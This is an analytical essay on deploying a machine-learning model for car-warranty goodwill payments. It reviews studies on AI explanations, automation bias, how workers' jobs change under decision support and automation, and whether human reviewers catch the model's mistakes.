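Researchers have run experiments of this kind on other decisions, and the closest in subject matter is about used-car prices. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. They chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time, according to three automotive experts. Half of the participants also received a written explanation of the advice.

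| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Explanations made people about three percentage points more accurate because they followed the advice more often and it was usually right. They did not become measurably better at rejecting wrong advice. Participants were right in 62% to 67% of cases, depending on the version of the display, but would have been right in 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

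Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the technical data. They followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and rejected 35.8% of wrong advice, compared with 41.9% without these assessments, which should have helped them notice when the evidence conflicted. The change came mainly from cars for which the two assessments agreed. A car maker that uses a language model to read dealers' comments should therefore be careful about showing assessors that its output matches the payment model's, since they may treat the match as proof.

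The participants were not professionals, and assessors might do better. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested SHAP-type explanations on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases. Most of the authors work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software. They compared showing the model's score alone with also showing contributions calculated in one of eight ways, which differ in how they fill in missing facts. None of the eight reliably improved accuracy. Three raised the odds that analysts would report greater confidence by 49% to 58%. The version that seems closest to BMW's raised those odds by only 11%, which may be chance, so the result is less worrying for BMW than the study's overall conclusion suggests.

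This study also casts doubt on whether technical tests can substitute for tests with people. Explanations that did better on standard measures, including a replacement test similar to BMW's, were not clearer to analysts. BMW's tests help find faults in the explanation software, but they do not show that an assessor will understand the explanation or make better decisions with it.

Other types of explanation may work better than SHAP. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people judge loan applications with no AI, with a prediction alone, or with a prediction and one of four types of explanation. Neither SHAP nor counterfactuals improved accuracy enough to meet the study's strict threshold for significance. In a later, exploratory analysis, counterfactuals did appear to improve accuracy, though less when the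 prediction was already right. If this holds up, they may help people notice wrong predictions, as a reviewer must, although participants found them harder to understand. The confidence displayed with the prediction had a much clearer effect, with high confidence more than tripling the odds that people would agree with the AI.

BMW's assessors preferred text explanations, but the evidence on them is mixed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports how often people switched to the AI's suggestion when it differed from their first choice. With text explanations, people without AI experience switched 76.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text barely helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones. People with AI experience switched 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong, and they did worse with bar charts.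 More eloquent text probably wouldn't help. In the experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on predictions without making people more accurate, and fewer people outperformed the AI when the explanations were persuasive.

Each of these tasks has an answer that the researchers can treat as correct, and most participants were amateurs, so the percentages will not apply to goodwill payments. Still, assessors who like an explanation may not be better at catching mistakes.

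*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research showing that explanations can stop people from accepting wrong suggestions if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A list of SHAP contributions does little to make checking easier, because the assessor still has to work out what the payment should be. She could check the recommendation more easily if she saw the relevant row of the decision matrix next to the car's mileage and age, with a link to the service record.

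### Does an explanation make a payment auditable?

Haas and colleagues used explanations partly because supervisors wanted to check that the model followed BMW's goodwill strategy. We can test whether SHAP allows this by adding a guideline to the three-fact example. Suppose the national sales company decides to pay no more than 50% for cars with over 120,000 km. The model recommends 70% for a car with 140,000 km, and the explanation lists high mileage as a reason to pay less and regular servicing as a reason to pay more. The explanation sounds sensible and describes the model correctly, but the payment exceeds the guideline by 20 percentage points.

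An auditor would discover this without SHAP, by comparing the mileage and the recommendation with the guideline. SHAP shows which inputs moved the model's output away from the baseline. She also needs to know what the company had decided to pay, which is not in the model. If the company has no written policy, she has nothing to compare the payment to, even with a perfect explanation.

The model imitates assessors, so SHAP can only explain why the model predicts that an assessor would pay 70%. If assessors have always been too strict with a certain engine, the explanation will correctly list the engine as a reason for a low payment. SHAP also doesn't explain the assessor's final decision. If she raises the recommendation to 100% after watching the dealer's video, her reason is in the video, and only she can record it.

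Explanations are more useful for raising questions. An auditor might find that the dealer's requested percentage often adds 20 points or more to the recommendation, and ask whether BMW wants to reward dealers for asking for more. Averaging the size of each fact's contributions over thousands of requests would show her which facts generally affect the model's recommendations most. Haas and colleagues noticed that explanations led to discussions about the model's fairness and possible biases in assessors' own decisions, which a percentage alone would probably not have done.

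A model may treat owners of cheap and expensive cars differently even if an explanation shows that the vehicle series contributes almost nothing. Expensive cars also have expensive parts, so the same preference could enter through the parts costs. To check for this, the auditor would have to compare payments for similar faults across series.

### What to tell dealers and customers

A customer who receives nothing will want to know why, whether or not she has a legal right to an explanation. A counterfactual explanation can help her respond. If the dealer tells her that BMW would have paid 50% with a complete service history, she can send in the invoices from the independent garage that serviced her car. She can also object if the recorded mileage is wrong. A SHAP list would show her that her service history counted against her, but not whether correcting it would change the result.

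For fraud detection, *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) recommends a similar split between explanation methods, with SHAP as the default, counterfactuals for people who want to contest a decision against them, and rules for compliance documents. This matches an earlier recommendation for predicting which employees will leave, but both come from the same scoring scheme with the same ratings of each method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests would be.

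If a company gives customers SHAP-based reasons, it should first check that they are stable. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes a credit card default model, built with XGBoost like BMW's, in which the importance ranking of some variables varied widely. The study advises caution about including such variables in the reasons a lender gives to rejected applicants. Customers refused a goodwill payment would also have cause to complain if the main reason changed each time someone ran the explanation.

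Haas and colleagues thought dealers and customers would like counterfactuals because they could learn from them how to maximise the manufacturer's payment. Some of what they learn would be harmless or even welcome, such as the value of regular servicing. But counterfactuals could also help dealers manipulate the recommendation, because dealers enter the defect code, the cost estimates and the percentage they want. If a counterfactual shows that a different defect code would have turned a refusal into full payment, a dealer may use that code the next time a fault could plausibly fit either one.

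Even without explanations, dealers can learn from past payments how to get more money. In the earlier example, BMW paid 50% of labour and 100% of parts. A dealer who expects the same split can move €200 from labour to parts and receive €100 more for an identical repair. Counterfactual explanations would speed up this learning. They would help dealers much more than customers, because a dealer files many requests and can combine the answers, while a customer may file one in several years. Customers of small or honest dealers would then lose out to customers whose dealers knew how to fill in the form to get a higher payment.

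BMW could limit the problem by giving counterfactuals only for facts it can verify, such as age, mileage and service records. These would keep most of their value for a customer with a genuine grievance. They would not help if the dealer had entered the wrong defect code, so the customer would also need a way to have a person reassess the fault. BMW could also watch for changes in how dealers fill in requests. If many estimates suddenly fall just below an amount at which the model recommends more generous payments, dealers have probably found the threshold.

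## How does the assessor's work change?

Haas's staged rollout would change an assessor's job twice, first when she starts to see the model's recommendations and again when the model settles the clear requests itself:

| | Before the model | Decision support | Selective automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her requests | All those the rules reject | The same | The unclear ones, plus any sample for checking the model |
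| Her starting point | The file, often with a decision matrix | The file and a recommendation | The file, perhaps with a much less reliable recommendation |
| Purpose of her decision | Paying the dealer | Paying the dealer and retraining the model | Paying the dealer, retraining the model and checking it |

Haas and his colleagues tested models on past requests and asked assessors about explanations, but they did not observe assessors during either change. The evidence below comes from people in comparable jobs, mainly bank loan consultants, and most of it is from interviews.

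### A bank that took the decision away

*What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) studies a German banking group with about 135,000 employees, referred to as Main Finance. Its loan consultants used to decide whether a private customer got a loan and on what terms. A software supplier first gave them a tool whose recommendations they were free to ignore. In 2017 the supplier launched a version that makes the decision itself for loans of up to $100,000. Main Finance thus moved from decision support to automation much as Haas proposes for goodwill, except that it left no difficult cases to its consultants.

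The researchers give the example of a customer who wants $80,000 to renovate his house. In the old process, a consultant who has known him for years overlooks his occasional overdrafts and a loan from another bank, and he gets the money in just under four weeks. In the new process, she types his details into fixed fields, and within minutes the screen shows a refusal because he has too much debt. She cannot change the result or add anything in his favour, but she still has to explain the refusal to him.

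The bank made the change because it was losing customers to faster online banks (Mayer, Strich and Fiedler, 2020, *Unintended Consequences of Introducing AI Systems for Decision Making*) and blamed its high default rate on inconsistent, subjective decisions by consultants. Strich and colleagues write that defaults fell and profits rose afterwards, though they give no figures. A bank can eventually check its lending decisions against who repays, but BMW has no such test for goodwill. It would therefore find it harder to convince assessors that a model does their job better.

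In 2019 the researchers interviewed 39 consultants, 14 managers at the bank and 11 people at the supplier. The consultants' reactions depended on their experience. Those who used to make loan decisions themselves had seen their role as solving problems, and one compared it to being a mayor or a pastor. Now they felt like data entry assistants. They had also lost status, because the bank could move people from the front desk into the same job after a short course.

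The newcomers liked the system, which had given them a better job. One of them said that because the system makes the decision, "you can't actually make mistakes". When customers complained about a refusal, newcomers could show them the result on the screen and were glad to stay out of the argument. A staff survey that averaged the two groups might have shown no effect on how people felt about their work.

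The interviews took place at one bank, at one point in time after the change. German labour law also often prevents companies from dismissing or demoting employees whose tasks a machine has taken over, so consultants elsewhere might have had more to fear. The comparison with goodwill is also imperfect, because an assessor with decision support keeps the authority the consultants lost, and under selective automation the dealer, rather than the assessor, delivers the model's decisions.

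In *When artificial intelligence puts the question of meaning to loan consultants*, a University of Passau article on the study, Fiedler advises companies to think in advance about what they will tell employees who ask what their role is now. A car maker would need different answers for assessors who have set payments for 20 years and for those hired after it introduces the machine-learning model.

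### When a recommendation becomes an instruction

An assessor's right to override the model is worth less if exercising it is a nuisance. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they use: six doctors, five bankers, and five people whose systems allocate work or recommend management decisions. The doctors regarded overriding the system as a normal part of their job. A recruiting director's system also only made recommendations, but his team usually followed them and had to give reasons only when they disagreed. "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team," he said.

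Both arrangements would count as decision support, and a car maker could slip from the doctors' version into the recruiter's by adding a single field to a form. Suppose the software requires a written reason only when the assessor departs from the recommendation. Auditors need that reason, but writing it might take her three minutes. If she thinks 60% would be fairer than the recommended 50% but accepts 50% to save time, the customer loses about €205 on the €2,053.12 bill from the earlier example. Small corrections would probably disappear first, and the records would then overstate how often assessors agree with the model.

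Asking assessors to explain a random sample of their acceptances, as well as their overrides, would make the effort of accepting and overriding more equal. It would also give auditors written reasons for some of the accepted recommendations.

### Explaining the payment to the dealer

*Let Me Explain* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compares three groups of experts who had to present a system's decisions to clients and could not easily overrule them. The groups were loan consultants at a German bank, seed sorters at a biotechnology company and recruiters at a consumer goods firm. The bank is probably Main Finance again, because it is the same size and made the change in the same year, and the two studies share a researcher. The researchers watched the consultants for about 31 days and each of the other groups for at least 170, and interviewed both experts and clients.

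The loan consultants often could not understand the reasons the system gave. One was puzzled by a refusal for an "unstable financial situation" when the applicant had an above-average income and no debts. Many kept the screen turned away from the customer and gave their own reasons. One consultant found it convenient to say that inflation or the currency market had led to new income thresholds. Another told a customer that his credit history was the problem, and stuck to this after the customer said he had no outstanding debts.

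Customers seldom argued, because they assumed the consultant knew best. Some planned to try another bank. The consultants therefore never found out how unconvincing they had been, and they were still explaining decisions this way years later. For anyone who wants to hold the bank to account, an invented reason is worse than none, because the customer may spend months correcting a problem that had nothing to do with the refusal.

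The seed sorters started out in the same way. They had always judged seeds by sight and touch, and when a machine took over, they told the company's supply chain managers that a batch was poor because of its colour, whether or not this was the machine's reason. But the managers kept asking for better answers because they had to decide which country to send each batch to. The sorters began to study the machine's images and ran small research projects on how image features related to results in the field. Eventually they met the managers every week, and the managers relied on them more than before.

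The recruiters had a different problem. Senior managers had never thought much of their judgement, so the recruiters were happy to show them a computer's personality scores instead. When the managers complained that the scores meant nothing without a reference point, the recruiters spent four months with the developers designing a report that compared each candidate with strong and weak employees. The managers used it eagerly. One wanted to hire a candidate who had divided the interviewers, partly because she had the highest score.

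Mayer and colleagues conclude that how experts explain such decisions depends on whether clients regard the experts' knowledge as special and whether the two sides meet often enough for the experts to learn what clients need. The three cases fit this conclusion, but the workplaces also differ in many other ways. The study looked at whether clients accepted the explanations, not whether the explanations were true. The seed sorters checked theirs against results in the field. The recruiters became more persuasive, but the study does not show that they recommended better candidates.

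A dealer is more like the seed company's managers than a bank customer, because he files many requests and will notice if the answers are useless. He may also resemble the senior managers who doubted the recruiters, since he has examined the car and the assessor has seen only the file. She may then be tempted to tell him only that the system recommends 50%, which would be misleading with decision support because she could have paid 70% and chose not to. It would be better to name the missed service, which the dealer can dispute if the records are wrong, and the guideline that makes it matter.

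A customer who asks for goodwill is in much the same position as the bank's customers. She may ask only once in several years, and she hears the decision from a dealer who did not make it. One of the bankers in Lee and colleagues' study said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." If the manufacturer gives the dealer no reason, he may well make one up, as the loan consultants did. If the model settled the request alone, no assessor has looked at the file, so the dealer has nobody to ask. A company that automates payments therefore needs people who can open a file and answer a dealer's questions, which reduces the saving.

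The bankers also had little opportunity to enter unusual circumstances into the system. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt because of a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. A BMW dealer can write a comment, but the published model does not use it as input, so reading it is the part of the job that most clearly remains with the assessor.

### Does the skill disappear?

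The experienced loan consultants felt that the system had deskilled them, but nobody tested their skills or those of the other workers in these studies. The evidence therefore shows only how people feel about their abilities.

An assessor could lose practice at judging requests. If 16 assessors share 10,000 requests, each judges 625. If a model settles 7,000 of these, each assessor is left with about 190, nearly all of them unclear. With decision support, an assessor still sees all 625 but may seldom have to work out a figure from the file herself.

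New assessors may be worse off, because people usually learn what a normal request looks like from the easy ones. A doctor in Lee and colleagues' study said the systems were too opaque to help her during training, and she learned to use them only after developing her own judgement in other ways. A radiologist complained that his system showed experts and trainees the same information, although an expert wants a brief warning and a trainee needs the reasoning.

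New staff may also learn less from their colleagues. The bank's newcomers could ask the supplier questions by live chat, and one was pleased that colleagues did not have to know. This privacy probably encouraged people to ask more, but the experienced consultants in the next office no longer heard the questions. Those consultants predicted that the newcomers would be helpless if the system went offline. They had an obvious interest in saying so, although some newcomers admitted that they could not convincingly explain why the system had refused a loan.

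The seed sorters are the best evidence on the other side, since they lost one skill and acquired another. However, they could compare the machine's images with what grew in the field, while assessors have no later result to check the model against. An assessor could still learn where the model tends to go wrong, for example that it recommends too little when the dealer's comment documents an earlier complaint about the same noise. Some of what assessors forget may also not matter much. The consultant in the renovation example used her personal knowledge of the customer to approve a loan that the bank came to think it should refuse.

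Strich and colleagues suggest that experienced employees train and supervise new ones. This is sensible, but it works only while the company still has people who learned the job without the model. Assessors could also keep in practice by judging a random sample of requests before they see the model's recommendations. The company needs such a sample anyway to check the model. A 5% sample of the 7,000 automated requests would give each of the 16 assessors only about 22 requests, so the company might want a larger one.

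It could also test for loss of skill, even though most goodwill requests have no right answer. Some files contain something every competent assessor should notice, such as a guideline that settles the request or an invoice showing that the fault began under warranty. If assessors miss more of these a year after the launch than before it, they have lost some skill.

### More time for the difficult requests?

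Companies often say that automation frees experts for the cases that need them. There is some support for the idea that certain cases need experts. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, studied how bank staff work with automated credit models and considers human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

Banks do not always use the saved time this way. According to BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, employees are mostly no longer involved where banks have fully automated instalment loans. With new clients they may still document the credit rating, confirm the terms and enter them in the contract, which takes little expertise. At Main Finance, consultants said they had more time for cross-selling. Some of this may have helped customers, as when a consultant combined several expensive loans into a cheaper one. But the system still decided unusual applications automatically,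 like all the others.

Selective automation is better in this respect, because it sends the unclear requests to people by design. Whether they have time for them is up to the company. Suppose an assessor needs five minutes for a clear request and 20 for an unclear one:

| For 10,000 requests | Assessors judge all | Model settles 7,000 clear ones |
|---|---|---|
| Clear requests | 583 hours | 0 hours |
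| Unclear requests | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Total | 1,583 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Average per request | 9.5 minutes | 20 minutes |

The model settles 70% of the requests but saves only 37% of the assessors' time, because the requests it leaves them take longer than average. If the company cut their hours by 70%, they would have 9.5 minutes for each request that needs 20. Keeping the old productivity target would have the same effect. An assessor who used to complete about six requests an hour can now complete three, so she would look half as productive.

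An assessor's time is also better spent on some requests than on others. Some requests are unclear only because the model cannot read the dealer's comment, and an assessor may settle them in two minutes. Her experience is most useful with a new type of car or an unfamiliar defect. But if assessors disagree about the policy itself, another 20 minutes with the file will not help much. They should be able to send such requests to the business specialists who write the guidelines.

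### What the log shows a manager

Once a model makes recommendations, the company can record each one next to what the assessor paid. A manager can then see how often each assessor overrides the model, and perhaps how long she had the file open. (In Germany, a works council may have a say in such monitoring.)

The bank's supplier closely monitored the loan consultants. Its former chief executive said the company could see when a consultant received a refusal, changed an entry and tried again. Some consultants deliberately changed entries to get approvals. CleverLoan, the researchers' name for the system, refused applicants who had only recently moved to Germany, but it did not check how long they had lived there. One consultant explained that changing one year to two could turn a refusal into an approval. The supplier introduced software to detect such patterns. The company usually ignored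 individual cases, partly because correcting a typing error leaves the same trace, but it stepped in when it found a cluster at one branch.

These consultants falsified data because they had no honest way to disagree. An assessor who can enter her own percentage doesn't need to. If BMW made overrides difficult, she might instead suggest that the dealer resubmit the request with a more promising defect code. The company can use an open override to see where its model and its assessor differ. If the defect code is false, the payment matches the recommendation, so an auditor sees nothing wrong and the company trains its next model on a defect the car never had.

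A target for overrides would be particularly harmful under selective automation. If assessors disagreed with the model on 22% of the requests left to them, as in the BMW test for labour, and a manager wanted overrides on no more than 5%, the assessors would have to accept more than three quarters of the recommendations they considered wrong.

Comparisons between assessors can also mislead. Suppose 16 assessors with identical judgement each handle 100 such requests a month and override the model whenever they disagree with it, on average 22% of the time. In a typical month, their highest and lowest override rates would differ by about 15 percentage points by chance alone. A manager who did not know this might praise one assessor and reprimand another because of random variation.

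Pressure to comply may work only temporarily. Crew members at a chain told Lee and colleagues that someone came in regularly to check whether they were following the scheduling system. One said they obeyed it for a while after each visit, then went back to doing what they preferred. A supply chain analyst sided with the managers because one person who ignores the system can disrupt everyone else's work. This is a fair concern about schedules but applies much less to goodwill payments, where one assessor's payment hardly affects another's unless they share a budget.

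The same log can help assessors if they can see it and compare their averages with their colleagues'. An assessor who learns that she pays eight points less on similar requests is more likely to ask openly whether she is too strict if the answer does not go into her performance review.

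## Do human reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

Decision support relies on the assessor to stop wrong payments. She can do this only if she has the information to notice a bad recommendation, the time to look for one, the skill to judge it and the authority to change it. An article in FedScoop, which covers American government technology, points out that an organisation can satisfy a requirement for human review with a person who has none of these. Even an assessor who has all four must still disagree with the model in the right cases.

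### When overrides make things worse

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 80 are wrong because they break a written guideline or overlook a documented fact. An assessor overrides 60 recommendations. Twenty of them were wrong, and she corrects them. The other 40 were right, and she replaces them with wrong amounts. The number of wrong payments is then

80 − 20 + 40 = 100

If BMW had simply paid what the model recommended, there would have been 80.

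The assessor spotted mistakes four times as often as she would have by chance, since only about five of 60 randomly chosen recommendations would have been wrong. She still does harm because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by more than eleven to one, so she has many more chances to make a right payment wrong than to correct a wrong one. If all mistakes matter equally, her overrides help only when more than half of them replace a wrong recommendation with a right one.

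Her override rate is 6%, which a manager can read from the log. The same rate can accompany very different results:

| Wrong recommendations among the 60 she overrides | Wrong payments afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 140 |
| 20 | 100 |
| 30 | 80 |
| 60 | 20 |

A higher rate would not be reassuring either. If she overrode 120 recommendations and was still right about a third of them, 120 payments would be wrong. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore advises organisations to combine correction rates with the reasons for corrections, the time spent on reviews, the reviewers' training and a close reading of individual cases. The amounts matter too, because the assessor may well have done more good than harm if her 20 corrections turned refusals into full payments and the 40 payments she made wrong were each off by ten percentage points.

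The same assessor might be more useful under selective automation. She catches a quarter of the wrong recommendations and spoils about 4% of the right ones. If she reviewed 1,000 unclear requests and the model was wrong about 220 of them, she would correct 55 and spoil 34, leaving 199 wrong payments instead of 220. But this assumes that she judges difficult requests as well as easy ones. *Rise of the Machines* describes a randomised experiment in which an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits on car loans than human underwriters did, with 6.8% lower default rates. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans and much worse on risky and complex ones. They were making their own decisions rather than reviewing recommendations, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that people do best on difficult cases.

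### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake it can cause. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. An assessor might refuse a request because the model recommends 0%, even though the dealer has attached an invoice showing that the fault began under warranty. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem, such as a parts estimate at twice the usual price, because the system did not flag it.

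People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and ignore a system's recommendations after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than they are. The assessor in the example may be making both mistakes, since she accepts 60 wrong recommendations and rejects 40 right ones.

Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks where people look for a fact, such as a fault in an aircraft, and algorithm aversion in tasks where people predict what others will do. Deciding whether to make a goodwill payment is neither kind of task, so we can't tell from this research which tendency to expect from assessors.

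### Workers who noticed wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from a fault in a tool used to screen reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether each report needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk of a child being removed from home was 18 or above, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case. For some time, database queries returned zeros instead of real information, which made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga and her colleagues could therefore study how trained staff reacted to bad advice in real cases, which would have been unethical to set up as an experiment.

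The study analysed 11,802 reports. Workers sent 66% of the cases labelled mandatory to be investigated, and 57% of the cases given that label by mistake. Some of the mislabelled cases would have gone forward anyway, since workers sent about 45% of all cases, but the nine-point difference suggests that workers noticed only some of the mistaken labels.

The call workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher for a visit, compared with about 30% of the others. The social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and 15% of the others, so the call workers' suspicions seem to have been well founded. When a score was too high, the call workers' decisions differed clearly from those in other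 cases only at the top of the scale.

In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from what the model would have produced with the correct data, so the workers were catching faulty inputs. An assessor might similarly notice an extra zero in the mileage. She would find it much harder to notice that the model had learned from an overly strict guideline, particularly if she had learned the job from the same guideline.

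De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. The workers had the access and the time to listen to the call and look up the original records, and they had learned to make the decision before the tool existed. They could not separate the effects of these conditions. A car maker can give its assessors access to the original documents, but those it hires after the model's launch will not have learned to decide without it. An assessor whose screen draws on the same faulty database as the model will have nothing to compare the recommendation with.

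### Lenders who knew their customers

Discretion can also help when the model works as intended but lacks information. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), a working paper published in a journal the next year, reports an experiment with 428 lenders, in this case suppliers that let their business customers pay later. The lenders used credit limits recommended by a scoring company, Credit2B. In November 2018, Credit2B gave about half of them a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, with instructions to use it to add their own expertise and private information.

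The lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the control group. Their customers' later payment behaviour and credit scores also improved more, but this advantage came entirely from private companies with no public accounts and no presence on social media. For other borrowers, the discretion made no measurable difference to credit risk. Lenders were also more likely to have recorded a comment about the borrowers for whom they departed furthest from the model, which is consistent with their having information that was not in the model.

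Where several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks than the control group, but their sales grew more. The lenders may have considered these overrides good business, even though they were mistakes by the model's standard. An auditor faces the same problem when an assessor pays more than the model recommends to keep an important dealer happy, because whether that is a mistake depends on whether the company wants to reward important dealers.

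The experiment ran for only a few months, and one of the researchers sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Both groups could depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine. Credit2B did not save the slider's settings, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent. A car maker that wanted to learn from its assessors' overrides would need to keep better records.

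*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more soft information, the kind a dealer's comment contains, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

### People who neither follow nor correct

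Reviewers can disagree with a model often and still let its faults through. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports this result from a European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom they would hire or lend money to. The applicants were real people who had taken an arithmetic test or played a trust game, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

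One group decided alone. A second got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the second and third groups which kind of AI they had, and warned the third that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

People did not follow the advice closely in either group, and the warning made no difference to how closely they followed it. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by accepting all the advice. Yet the generic AI changed whom people chose overall. People who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men.

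Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because people overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences. A manager who looked only at the override rate would have mistaken this for independent judgment. In interviews, some participants also said they had no feedback on whether their decisions were right and wanted guidance on when to override. The task was artificial, but assessors of goodwill requests have the same complaint.

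Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports another experiment, in which adding a human monitor made people more willing to use an automated system but made its decisions less accurate. The monitors were less likely to intervene when the system's recommendations were worst.

The evidence on judges is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that judges often override recommendations. In one study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they were better at telling which of their additional information mattered. The review rates the overall evidence as weak. If assessors differ in the same way, a company might do better to identify who overrides well than to ask everyone to override more or less often.

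### Measuring influence without a right answer

All these studies need a standard for judging whether a recommendation is wrong. An experiment in college admissions avoids this by measuring only how much the recommendation influences the decision. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models for a selective American university. The models were about equally accurate but were trained on slightly different past data, and they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

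Applicants were not noticeably more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher of the two scores, even when the scores were far apart. An accident of modelling therefore made little difference to who was admitted, which is good for applicants. But the officers may have paid little attention to the scores, in which case they would have ignored a good score as readily as a bad one. The university also presented the score as a rough signal for setting priorities. A recommendation to pay 70% may well have more influence, because it is a complete answer that an assessor can accept with one click.

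A car maker could copy this design to measure how independent its assessors are, without having to know what any customer deserved. For example, two equally accurate models might differ by an average of 20 percentage points on the requests where they disagree. If customers whose assessor saw the higher figure receive 15 points more than those whose assessor saw the lower one, three quarters of an arbitrary difference between the models has carried over into payments.

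### Rules that require a human

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and the policies make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm because people assume a reviewer will catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can then blame the reviewer. Green also objects to treating overrides as quality control, because people often override good recommendations and accept bad ones.

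He would require agencies to show, before they introduce an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed oversight. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process. A private company has no equivalent of public approval for its goodwill budget, but it can take the first step. Before launching decision support, it could test whether its assessors catch enough of the model's mistakes to make up for the good recommendations they wrongly change.

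One reasonable objection to Green's view is that the call workers in Allegheny County did catch mistakes and the lenders did improve some decisions. In both cases, though, people had information that the model lacked or had received incorrectly. That suggests a company should design its reviews around such information rather than just tell reviewers to stay alert.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

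*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI. Assessors might be protected against this if they decide on a figure before seeing the model's recommendation. An assessor who has already written down 40% has a reason to recheck the case when the model recommends 80%.

There is little direct evidence. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically. The article is an interview with one of the researchers, published by his own university, and encouraging reviewers to be critical is a milder measure than asking them for their own figure first. In the pricing experiment described earlier, aluminium salespeople did set a price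 before they saw the model's, and profits rose. People in the experiment on text explanations also gave their own answer first, but many still switched to wrong suggestions.

Having the assessor decide before she sees the model's figure is more clearly useful as a measurement. If the company records her first figure, the model's figure and the final payment, it can see when she changed her mind and, on files with a clear answer, whether the change was an improvement. The company needs a random sample of independent decisions to test its model, and that sample can provide these first figures. The company might also ask for them on expensive requests.

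### A second independent reading

A second assessor may notice what the first one missed, but the benefit depends on how the company combines their answers. Suppose both have the same abilities as the assessor in the first example, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| Who can override the model | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations spoilt | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor alone | 20 | 40 | 100 |
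| Either of two | 35 | 78 | 123 |
| Only both together | 5 | 2 | 77 |

If either assessor can override the model, the second reading makes things worse. If both must agree, they catch only five of the 80 mistakes and make three fewer wrong payments than the model alone, which is a small gain for so much work. A company would gain more by having someone reread only the 60 overrides. If this second reader judged 80% of them correctly, she would confirm 16 of the good overrides and eight of the bad ones, leaving 72 wrong payments.

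Allegheny County had a partial version of this, since workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a case that the tool had labelled mandatory. They still closed about a third of these cases, so the requirement did not prevent disagreement. But supervisors knew what the worker wanted to do, so they did not judge the case independently. Workers also needed this approval only when they disagreed with the tool, which gave them a reason to agree. A company that rereads only overrides gives its assessors a similar reason to accept recommendations, so it should reread some acceptances too.

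A second model is cheaper than a person as the second reader, but it may catch few extra mistakes. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight versions of a GPT-4o system sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister by topic. All eight agreed on about 900 questions, but their answer differed from the human coders' on 191 of those. The eight versions used the same underlying model, so they were likely to share its mistakes. Two goodwill models trained on the same assessors' decisions would also be likely to share mistakes.

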